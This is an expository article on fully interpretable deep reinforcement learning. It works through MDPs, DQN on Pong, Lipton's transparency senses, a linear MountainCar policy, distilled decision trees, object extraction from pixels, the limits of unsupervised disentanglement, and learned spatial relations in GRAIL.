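# Fully interpretable deep reinforcement learning and why it is hard for high-dimensional tasks

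## Background: how a deep reinforcement learning agent works and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers, which let the agent work directly from camera images or video. The trained networks are very hard to understand, because a person who inspects one finds a large set of numbers but no explanation of why the agent took a particular action, such as turning left. Research on interpretable reinforcement learning tries to build agents that people can understand by examining their parts. In a fully interpretable agent, people would be able to understand every part: the inputs, the model of how the world responds, the reward, and the rule for choosing actions.

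Interest in understanding these agents is largely practical. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) judge in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning is not yet mature enough for high-stakes uses such as driving and medicine, where engineers need to inspect what an agent has learned before they deploy it. An agent that does well in training may be relying on an accidental feature of its images, and inspection is one way to find that out.

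### An agent that plays Pong

The Atari 2600 game Pong is simple enough to introduce the basic terms. In the version researchers commonly use, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. At each step the agent receives an observation, an image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers between 0 and 255. The agent then chooses one of six joystick actions (do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, or left with fire), and the game returns the next image and a reward. The reward is one point when the ball gets past the opponent and minus one when it gets past the agent's own paddle, so it is zero on nearly every step.

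Researchers describe this loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, the possible situations of the game, and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$ scores each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the game got there. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) leaves $\gamma$ out of the definition and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes it, but the difference doesn't matter here.

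The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. A Pong agent trained that way would have no reason to move towards a ball still in the middle of the court, because the movement itself earns nothing.

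Since rewards come so late, many methods have the agent estimate how promising its situation is. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

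$$Q^{*}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s', a')\right].$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning trains an agent to estimate this value. After each action, the agent sees the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and moves its estimate $Q(s, a)$ slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. Over many games, the penalty for a missed ball spreads back to the moments when the paddle should have started moving. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. That value is a single forecast of total reward and doesn't show which future event the forecast depends on.

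All this assumes that the agent sees the state, but in Pong it does not, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding a set of possible observations and a rule for how the hidden state produces them. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a short history. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which became the textbook example of a deep agent. They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, for an input of 28,224 numbers. Stacking recovers the ball's motion, but the agent cannot see anything older than the stack. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) introduced Flickering Pong, a harder variant in which each screen has a 50% chance of going blank,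 and trained a network with an internal memory to keep track of the ball.

The size of the input depends more on how the game is displayed than on how complicated it is. The Farama Foundation also offers a version of Pong that gives the agent the console's 128 bytes of working memory instead of the picture. A person would describe the situation with even fewer numbers, mainly the ball's position and velocity and the vertical positions of the two paddles. No single pixel contains any of these numbers, so the agent has to compute them, or something else that serves the same purpose.

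DQN is a model-free agent, meaning that it learns Q-values from sampled play and never estimates the transition function. A model-based agent also learns the transition and reward functions, and uses them to look ahead or to practise without playing the real game. Murphy's reason for using a model is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment. Dreamer, a prominent recent model-based agent, learns a transition model (a "world model") and uses it to plan its behaviour. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), one fixed configuration of Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks and became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. A world model could in principle help people understand an agent, because it contains the agent's predictions of what will happen. But Dreamer's world model is itself a neural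 network, so it also has to be made readable.

### What the network adds, and why nobody can read it

In its original form, Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. This works for a maze of a few dozen squares but not for Pong seen as pixels, because there are far too many possible screens to store, and an entry for one screen doesn't help with another that differs by a single pixel. A neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable weights, can replace the table. It takes the image as input and outputs one Q-value for each action, and what it learns about one screen carries over to similar ones.

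Earlier agents mostly handled images by combining hand-designed features with a linear formula. DQN instead learned joystick actions directly from the screen, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts as a major achievement. The same network design, given no information about any particular game, beat earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. But dropping the hand-designed features also removed the part of the agent that a person could name.

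Mnih and colleagues' network is tiny by later standards. It has two layers of small image filters (16 in the first, 32 in the second), a layer of 256 units, and one output per action. For a game with six actions, those sizes imply about 678,000 weights, and choosing one action takes about three million multiplications. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than a month to choose one action. A later DQN had 1,693,362 parameters, according to *Policy Distillation* (2015).

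The network is hard to understand because of how it is trained as well as its size. Training adjusts each weight only to bring the Q-values closer to their targets, and no step favours keeping a concept such as "ball height" in one place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, describes single units as often polysemantic, meaning that a unit responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influences the behaviour connected with each. Some units do have a plain meaning. In the memory layer of the network that learned Flickering Pong, individual units became active when the agent missed the ball, or when the ball bounced off a wall. However, someone had to discover this by watching the network after training, and it doesn't guarantee that other units have a plain meaning too.

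Reinforcement learning agents are harder to understand than, say, image classifiers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points to the long-term consequences of actions, the mutual dependence of actions and states, and the fact that the agent gathers its own data by exploring. A paddle movement makes sense only in light of what the agent will do next, whereas a classifier labels each photograph independently. The same work describes deep policies as typically "essentially impossible to understand or trust", which is perhaps slightly stronger than the Flickering Pong units justify.

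### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Researchers can build the agent out of parts that people can read, or they can leave it opaque and explain it afterwards. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for the first, as a passive quality of the model, and "explainability" for the second, an active procedure that uses an outside method, usually after training. Usage in the field is looser. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, found no consensus on how to classify them and speaks of "explanations" in both cases, but still separates intrinsic methods from post-hoc ones.

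A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it explains. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a second translates the first one's internal state into a verbal explanation. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences may be plausible and still not describe how the agent decided. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, are only valid locally, and moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

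Lipton argues that such methods can provide useful information without reducing performance, and that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, without seeing how their brains work. But Lipton warns that developers may, deliberately or not, optimise explanations to satisfy an audience.

A common technique is to train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate an opaque policy. The result is an interpretable agent if the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the policy that chooses the actions. If the network keeps playing, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and it may choose different actions from the network on important screens.

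### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Even for models that people read directly, Lipton distinguished three meanings of "interpretable". He had supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in mind, and Glanois and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A Pong rule that compares the heights of the ball and paddle, then moves the paddle towards the ball, is easy to simulate. Simulatability depends on a model's size rather than its type, and Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's size can mean the size of the whole tree or the length of the path to one decision. The tree may be enormous while each path is short, so a person could check a single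 move without understanding how the tree plays in general.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model far too large to simulate can still be decomposable, but only if its inputs are meaningful. This is a problem for any policy that works on pixels, because a node that tests whether the pixel in row 97, column 140 is brighter than 120 has almost no intuitive meaning, even though the test itself is clear. Lipton advises caution even when the inputs are meaningful, because the weights of a linear model can shift with the choice of features. For instance, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes information about old age, infancy or weak immunity.

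Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. Linear models have it because their training provably converges to a unique solution. Q-learning with a table has a similar guarantee. Murphy notes that it converges to $Q^{*}$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

The guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. Murphy attributes the instability to three conditions occurring together, known as the deadly triad: the agent uses an approximating function, its training targets depend on its own estimates, and its data come from a policy other than the one it is learning about. In a classic counterexample with seven states and no rewards, the correct values are all zero, yet a standard learning rule makes the parameters grow without bound. DQN meets all three conditions. Mnih and colleagues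 trained it on random samples of stored past play, which smoothed learning in practice but did not restore the guarantee.

Glanois and colleagues give this last sense less weight because they focus on the trained agent. Someone could understand a convergence proof and still not know what a particular policy will do.

### Inputs, models and decisions

Lipton's senses of interpretability are of limited use for a whole agent. For the entire agent to be simulatable, its inputs, models and decision procedure would all have to be simple, which Glanois and colleagues observe may be hard to achieve in practical problems. They propose examining an agent component by component.

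Glanois and colleagues define an agent's inputs as the observations and anything else it receives, together with the processing they go through. Its models are the transition model and what they call the preference model, which is usually just the reward function but can be more abstract, such as a logic program. Decision-making covers the policy and the value functions. Different components of one agent can be interpretable to different degrees. Glanois and colleagues cite one approach that combines an uninterpretable input model with a simulatable reward and simulatable decision-making. Another has simple inputs and a simulatable reward, but its transition model and decision-making are only decomposable.

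Under this scheme, DQN playing Pong is only partly interpretable. Its reward is easy to understand, but it has no transition model, so it makes no predictions of the ball's movement that anyone could check. The scheme is hard to apply to its inputs and decisions, because a single network both extracts information from the pixels and scores the actions. Training adjusts all the weights together, and no boundary inside the network separates the two jobs. An engineer who wants to inspect them separately has to build the agent with such a boundary and decide what information can cross it.

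## What full interpretability requires

An agent is fully interpretable when a person can understand every component in the scheme of Glanois and colleagues: the inputs, the transition and reward models, and the decisions. A very readable reward function therefore does not make up for an unreadable policy.

Every part must be interpretable because explaining a single action usually involves all of them. For example, a car might brake because a pedestrian is ahead (an input), because it would otherwise hit the pedestrian (a transition), and because a collision is heavily penalized (a reward). If the input is a number with no known meaning, or the prediction comes from an opaque network, the explanation is incomplete.

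Every input variable that reaches the models or the policy must stand for something a person can name and check, such as the distance to the car in front. People must also be able to understand the step that turns an image into that distance, because this processing is part of the inputs. The transition model must show what the agent predicts will follow from an action, and the reward model must show what the agent gains or loses by it. To understand a decision, a person must be able to trace how the inputs led to the action and see which change in the inputs would have led to a different one.

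Taken literally, the definition excludes model-free agents such as DQN, because they have no transition model. A more lenient reading requires only that people can understand the components the agent does have.

Meaningful inputs are the first requirement, because everything else refers to them. Decomposability, in Lipton's sense, already depends on them, and a simpler rule cannot make up for their absence. For example, a reader cannot tell what $x_7$ is from the rule "if $x_7$ is above 1.97, turn left", however short the rule is. An engineer can try to replace an opaque policy with a readable one, but the result is only interpretable if the inputs have meaning.

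### A policy in three lines

MountainCar, a classic test problem, is small enough to check by hand. A car with a weak engine starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. On Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page, part of the documentation for a standard library of test environments, the observation consists of two numbers: the position $p$, from −1.2 to 0.6, and the velocity $v$, from −0.07 to 0.07. The flag is at 0.5. The action $a$ is 0 to accelerate left, 1 to do nothing and 2 to accelerate right. The car then moves according to

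$$v' = v + 0.001(a-1) - 0.0025\cos(3p), \qquad p' = p + v',$$

within the limits on position and velocity. The reward is −1 for every step, so the agent does best by reaching the flag quickly.

These equations show why the task is awkward. The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. Between positions −0.39 and 0.39, gravity pulls the car left harder than the engine can push it right, so the car can't drive straight up the hill and has to swing back and forth to gather speed.

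Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, printed a linear policy for this task. It computes one score for each action and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575 && \text{(left)}\\
y_1 &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63 && \text{(do nothing)}\\
y_2 &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 && \text{(right)}
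\end{aligned}$$

One decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. At position −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, the scores are:

| Velocity | Left | Do nothing | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | left |
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | right |
| +0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | right |

The policy pushes left when the car is rolling left and right when it is rolling right. From rest, it pushes right. This strategy is sensible because the engine adds energy to the swing whenever it pushes in the direction of motion.

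The summary is only approximate. The left and right scores are equal when $v = 0.0443p + 0.0133$. At position −0.5, the switching velocity is −0.0088, so the policy pushes right even if the car is drifting slowly left. The switching velocity rises as the car moves right and passes zero at about −0.30. Further up the right-hand slope, the policy pushes a slow car left for another swing while it is still moving right.

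The formulas also contain a mistake. Beyond position 0.41, the "right" score is never the highest at any velocity. A car at rest at 0.45, just short of the flag, would accelerate left and go back down the hill, even though its engine is strong enough to finish the climb from there. A car coming up from the valley is normally moving fast enough here to reach the flag anyway, so average scores may never reveal the mistake, but a reader can find it by hand from the formulas in a few minutes.

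In MountainCar, the inputs (position and velocity) are meaningful, the reward is obvious, and a person can work through every decision the policy makes. The transition equations are just as readable, but they are in Gymnasium's documentation, not in the policy. MountainCar therefore meets the lenient version of the definition, but it meets the strict version only if those equations count as part of the agent.

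### The same policy from pixels

If the agent instead receives the same input as DQN, four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, a linear policy of the same form needs 28,224 coefficients plus a constant for each of the three actions. The total rises from nine coefficients to 84,675.

If the car is a patch of constant brightness on a plain background, a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that increase steadily from left to right, gives its position. The difference between two such sums from successive frames gives its velocity. A linear policy on pixels could therefore choose nearly the same actions as the three-line version, but the words "position" and "velocity" would no longer appear in it. A reader can see from the coefficient −30.830 that faster movement to the right counts against pushing left. In the pixel version, that effect is spread across thousands of coefficients, each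 applied to the brightness of one pixel.

Training is also unlikely to produce such orderly weights. A pixel that the car never covers can have any weight, because the constant term can cancel its effect. Two policies could then behave identically but have very different weights. Fine details are also hard to find. If the track fills the width of the image, the switching velocity of −0.0088 corresponds to less than half a pixel of movement per step, so the boundary depends on slight changes of shade at the edges of the car.

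Using images also makes the other components harder to interpret. A transition model would have to predict 7,056 brightness values per frame instead of two numbers, and the condition that ends the penalties, "position at least 0.5", would become a pattern of pixels. An engineer could make everything readable again, including the three-line policy, by adding a component that measures position and velocity from the image, but people would then have to understand that component too.

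### Safety, performance, fidelity and training

People can prove that a policy is safe without understanding it. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether there is any state in which a simulated moon lander is close to the ground and the policy would push it downwards. If a solver proves that no such state exists, the property holds even if the policy is a neural network that nobody can read. But the proof covers only the question asked, and Kohler and colleagues call designing questions that cover all risks an open problem.

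A proof also depends on the model behind it. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that turns formally verified controllers into decision trees without losing their guarantees. One of these controllers, for cruise control, was originally a table covering 295,615 states. When the researchers reduced it to a very small tree, they noticed immediately that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away. The controller was correct for its model, but the model did not describe the intended behaviour, so the proof could not have caught this error.

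Interpretability also doesn't guarantee good performance. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted simple models to the choices of trained networks. One model, for the moon lander, was a linear formula over eight physical quantities, including height, velocity and angle. It is about as readable as the MountainCar policy, but it crashed the lander and earned −258% of the return of the network it copied. The formula predicts the number of the action and rounds it. Since 1 is the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, a value midway between left and right fires the main engine.

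Fidelity, the share of states in which a simple model agrees with the original, doesn't establish interpretability either, because a person may understand both models, one or neither. Higher fidelity also didn't mean higher return in another test on the lander. A decision tree agreed with a DQN network in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned only 46% of the network's return, while the logistic regression earned 198%. Fidelity matters when a simple model has to explain a network that still chooses the actions.

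Finally, the process that produces an agent can be understandable even when the agent is not, and vice versa. Tabular Q-learning has a convergence proof, but it can produce a table too long to read. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent, powered by a large language model, the source code of various environments and had it write policies as programs. Nobody can follow in detail how the language model arrives at its code, but people can read the code. For example, the program for one StarCraft battle makes a unit retreat when the nearest visible enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the unit has recently attacked.

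### Interpretable to whom?

Interpretability also depends on who the reader is. Glanois and colleagues mostly take the system designer's point of view, and point out that an end user or a legislator may find different things intelligible. Kohler and colleagues use a program's running time and size as proxies for human effort, and accept that a finding about interpretability is specific to the users, application and definition involved. The user studies they cite found decision trees easier to understand than equations. A passenger in the mountain car might prefer the sentence "it pushes the way it is rolling" to three formulas, but only the formulas reveal the mistake near the flag.

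Even specialists do not use the terms consistently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and often subjective. It keeps Lipton's three categories but uses "algorithmic transparency" for an open calculation from input to output, where Lipton meant the learning algorithm. Lipton calls "reasonable time" subjective too, but argues that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. No one could plausibly work through DQN's three million multiplications in a reasonable time.

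### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a lookup table. Ashok and colleagues describe a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. Software had produced a provably correct controller as a table with 26,244 entries, each pairing a set of room temperatures with heater settings. Every entry is meaningful, and using the table takes one lookup. But reading it at one entry per second would take more than seven hours, and the reader would then know thousands of separate facts but have no general idea of how the controller heats the building. A traffic controller in the same study had 16.6 million entries, which would take over six months to read at that rate.

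A tree with thousands of leaves is somewhat more interpretable, enough for reviewing individual decisions but not for approving the policy in advance. Standard tree learning turned the heating table into a tree with 2,703 tests, each comparing one room's temperature with a threshold. Ashok and colleagues considered it "far from being explainable". If the tree were evenly balanced, a decision would take about twelve tests, so an investigator could easily check why the heating was off on a particular night. But to be sure that no branch leads to a foolish decision, the investigator would have to go through the whole tree.

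The same building also shows that a large tree doesn't always reflect a complicated task. The original controller often allowed several safe settings for the same temperatures. Ashok and colleagues' method favours the settings that occur most often, so that more states can share a branch, and it reduced the tree from 2,703 tests to three. The resulting controller works like two ordinary thermostats, with one heater on when the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees and the other on when the fifth room is. This simplification requires states with more than one allowed action. An aircraft controller in the study allowed only one action per state, and its standard tree had 456,929 paths.

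A small decision tree over learned variables is the hardest case to judge, because it looks so much like a fully interpretable policy. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a neural network to compress four frames into 16 numbers, and then trained a tree on those numbers. The tree scored almost as well as two of the networks it imitated. In their worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Of the 76,141 training examples that reached this point in the tree, 99.7% had the same action. The printed tree is cut off at three levels, and the one they evaluated is larger.

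Anyone can follow those three comparisons, so the printed tree seems to meet Lipton's definition of simulatability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, would exclude it because the survey requires a simulatable model to be decomposable too. Under either definition, the tree is not fully interpretable, because people can't understand its inputs. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the decision into words, it wrote that the agent acted "because feature $F_{13}$ exceeded its root threshold". They also asked 50 people to work out the tree's choices from feature values such as 6,909.615. Someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could answer these questions correctly, so the test measures whether people can trace a tree, not whether they understand the agent.

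Qian and colleagues applied the same method to the moon lander, whose inputs had names from the start. One path through the resulting tree checks that the craft is descending, that its angular velocity is no more than 0.02, and that its descent is faster than 0.1, and then fires the main engine. This path is no shorter than the one for Ms. Pac-Man, but it makes sense immediately. Qian and colleagues list the Atari features' lack of clear meanings as a limitation, and hope to use vision-language models to supply them.

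### The claim to test

In a 2021 preprint of their survey, Glanois and colleagues concluded that few, if any, deep reinforcement learning methods with high-dimensional inputs are fully interpretable. They added that a highly interpretable method seemed out of reach of current techniques, especially for complex tasks like autonomous driving, even though such tasks require one. They repeated this claim almost word for word in the version published in *Machine Learning* in 2024, and suggested that engineers might achieve this by combining interpretable parts.

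They reason that an algorithm has to find a good policy and keep it readable at the same time, and that these aims conflict more as problems grow. Most of the fully interpretable policies they found by direct learning solved only toy problems.

The claim combines a statement about existing agents with a judgement about methods that may since have improved. A single good counterexample would greatly weaken the statement about existing agents, and Zhang and colleagues' programs come close to being one. The environment's source code contains a readable transition model and reward, and the policies are programs that outperformed standard model-free agents on 15 of 16 tasks that allowed interaction with the environment. But the researchers supplied the model instead of having the agent learn it, and they did not train the policies with deep reinforcement learning. Not every program is readable,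 either. For a simulated running robot, the coding agent chose a statistical regression fitted to 10,000 recorded steps, which is hardly easier to understand than a small network.

A real counterexample would have to start from images and let people follow how the agent identifies what the images show, what it predicts, what it values and why it chooses its actions. Driving makes this harder because no source code exists for the behaviour of other road users. The agent would have to learn a model of that behaviour from data, in a form people can read.

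## Inputs: from pixels to named objects and concepts

An agent that works from images needs a component that turns pixels into things a person can name. A name for a single pixel would soon be wrong, because what the pixel shows changes. In Pong, for example, the same pixel may show the ball in one frame and the empty court in the next.

Naming the inputs raises the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a program can have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every word is defined only by more Chinese words. Similarly, a program with a variable called "ball height" would run identically if the programmer renamed it $x_7$, so the name is accurate only if something ties the variable's value to the height of the actual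 ball. An engineer who wants readable inputs therefore has to check that each variable tracks the thing it is named after and that it encodes nothing else. Most of this section's evidence suggests that the second condition is much harder to meet.

### Finding the objects

An object extractor turns an image into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Some extractors learn from images alone. Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced one called SPACE and tested it on Atari games and other scenes. SPACE divides the image into a grid, and a neural network estimates whether each cell contains an object and, if so, its position, size, appearance, and depth relative to overlapping objects. A separate part of the network models the background. A decoder then redraws the image from these estimates, and training reduces the difference from the original while discouraging the use of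 too many objects. The network learns to find objects without labels because a few compact things on a background are an efficient way to redraw most scenes.

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues published in the same year, starts with a fixed number of "slots" instead of a grid. Each slot is a list of random numbers. The model divides the attention from each image location among the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. It then updates each slot's numbers using an average of the locations, weighted by that slot's share of each. After a few rounds, a decoder produces a partial image and a mask for each slot and combines them into a whole image.

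The results are only partly readable. SPACE's numbers for position and size have a meaning because of how the decoder uses them, but its description of an object's appearance is a code whose parts have no names. A slot consists entirely of such code, and slots have no fixed order, so the ball may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. Training a model to redraw the frame also gives little weight to small objects. The ball in Pong covers about eight of the frame's 33,600 pixels, so a model that leaves it out still redraws the frame almost perfectly.

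Supervised detectors avoid the naming problem by learning from images in which people have outlined and named the objects. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, returns a box, an outline, a category and a confidence score for each object. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) describes an image classifier that builds on such detectors and needs several more steps to turn detections into a readable input. It first discards boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain. Where two boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the higher confidence, and it limits the total number of boxes. It then crops the image to each remaining box, scores each crop for a list of concepts, and combines the scores from all the crops as input to a linear classifier.

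The way the system combines detection scores limits what the classifier can express. If it keeps only the highest score for each concept, the classifier's input shows that there is a dog but not that there are two, which matters for a category like "Pair of Pets" in the test set the paper introduces. Each threshold can also remove an object. If the system dropped a cyclist's box for being too small, someone who read only the final linear formula couldn't tell that the cyclist had been in the image.

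Newer segmentation models have made it much easier to find and name visible things. Meta's Segment Anything (2023) outlines almost any object a user points to, but doesn't name it. Meta's SAM 3 (November 2025) takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every instance in the picture. Meta reported that SAM 3 reached 75–80% of human performance on a benchmark with 270,000 concepts. These models are large neural networks whose internal computations nobody can follow, so they don't meet the strict requirement that people understand the step from image to object. But a person can check the outlines against the image, which is impossible with the hidden units of a DQN.

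### What unlabelled images cannot determine

Disentanglement means learning to represent each meaningful variable, such as height, speed or colour, in its own unit of a network. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without further assumptions. If a network could discover these variables by itself, people would only have to name them.

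Suppose that images come from $d \geq 2$ independent factors $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every original factor:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

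A model that has learned $f(z)$ can produce the same images as one that has learned $z$, because its decoder can undo $f$ first. The images alone therefore give no reason to prefer one model over the other.

The simplest example uses two independent factors with a standard normal distribution, say an object's horizontal position $z_1$ and vertical position $z_2$. Define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

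The new variables are also independent and standard normal, and they describe the image just as completely. But $u_1$ is neither the horizontal nor the vertical position, so a policy that used it would contain a number that looks readable but has no everyday name. Real factors may not be normally distributed, and the theorem covers those cases too.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the main methods of the time. The random seed and the settings affected the result more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

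Later work has identified assumptions under which a model can recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved that it can do so, up to their order and simple rescalings, if it also observes something that changes their distribution in enough different ways, such as a time index or a class label. Locatello and colleagues (2020) used pairs of images that differ in only some of the factors, and showed that it is enough to know how many changed, without knowing which. This condition suits reinforcement learning fairly well, because consecutive frames of a game usually have most things in common. Brady and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for whole objects, assuming that each pixel belongs to at most one object and that an object's parts depend on one another.

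None of these results provides names for the variables. A model that meets the conditions may have one unit that follows only the ball's height, but someone still has to find out which unit it is. Without any labels, the best outcome is a set of cleanly separated but unnamed variables.

### Reading the objects from the game's memory

Many studies of interpretable Atari agents skip object extraction and take the objects' positions from the console's 128 bytes of memory. OCAtari, a software library that Delfosse and colleagues released in 2023, translates those bytes into a list of objects with their positions. The translation depends on people having worked out what each byte stores. Ye, Milani and colleagues mention a small amount of noise in the positions OCAtari gives for the game Boxing.

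An agent that gets its objects from game memory through OCAtari may have very readable rules, but its success doesn't show whether readable inputs can come from pixels, because it didn't have to produce them. So for an agent like SCoBots, which passes its decisions through several layers of named concepts, it matters a great deal whether the objects came from the screen or from memory. Reading objects from memory is reasonable for studying the later components on their own, but it isn't possible outside games, where no memory holds the true position of a cyclist.

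### How "left of" gets its meaning

A list of objects contains positions, but readable policies usually need relations as well, as in the rule "go right if the player is left of a ladder". *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) studied how a reinforcement learning agent can learn what such a relation means, using three Atari games that each need a different sense of "left of". In Kangaroo, the player is left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform, because a ladder one floor up is no use. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, vertical position doesn't matter. In Skiing, "left of" means left of the midpoint between two flags further down the slope.

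Earlier agents of this type needed a programmer to write a separate definition for each game. GRAIL instead gives each relation a small neural network. The network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between the objects, as fractions of the screen size, and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The layer sizes imply 2,305 parameters, too many to follow by hand. But because the network has only two inputs, a single heat map can show everything it does, with the ladder at a fixed point and a colour for every possible position of the player.

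The meaning comes from two sources. One is the reward, since a useful definition leads to better play. The other is a language model, either Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which writes a generic definition of the relation as a short Python function before training begins. Shindo and colleagues need this second source because reward alone doesn't guarantee that a relation will match its name, and the agent might, for example, mix up left and right. The training loss combines the two:

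$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \left(1 - \gamma_{\text{CA}}\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c_{\text{CA}}\, L_{\text{CA}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and $L_{\text{CA}}$ measures how far the learned relation differs from the language model's definition over a grid of 49 by 49 positions. The coefficient $c_{\text{CA}}$ scales the penalty for this difference. If $\gamma_{\text{CA}}$ is 1, the penalty's weight falls to zero by the last training step $T$, and if it is 0, the weight stays constant.

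The average scores in two of the games show the effect. Shindo and colleagues measured these scores in simplified versions without enemies, where the logical rules alone chose the actions.

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o, not adjusted | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude, not adjusted | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward only | 1,280 | 953 |
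| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

If the pull is too strong, the agent is stuck with a generic definition that is easy to read but doesn't suit the game. The language models' unadjusted definitions are an extreme case, and an agent using them in Kangaroo earned less than a third of the expert score. Claude's version of "left of the ladder", for instance, covered nearly the whole height of the screen.

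If the pull is too weak, the relation may stop matching its name. In some Kangaroo runs with a low coefficient, "left of ladder" became true near an unrelated ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform whichever ladder it referred to. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. A reader who trusted the name would misread every rule that contained it. The score may not reveal this problem. In Seaquest, relations learned from reward alone still gave a score of 953, close to the 981 of GRAIL with Claude.

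Even the successful relations don't quite match their English names. In Skiing, GRAIL with Claude learned a "left of flag" relation that is true in a diagonal region above the flag and to one side, because the skier has to start steering before reaching it. In Kangaroo, scores rose as the relations moved away from the language model's definitions, so close agreement with them isn't a good measure of quality, and people still have to look at the heat maps.

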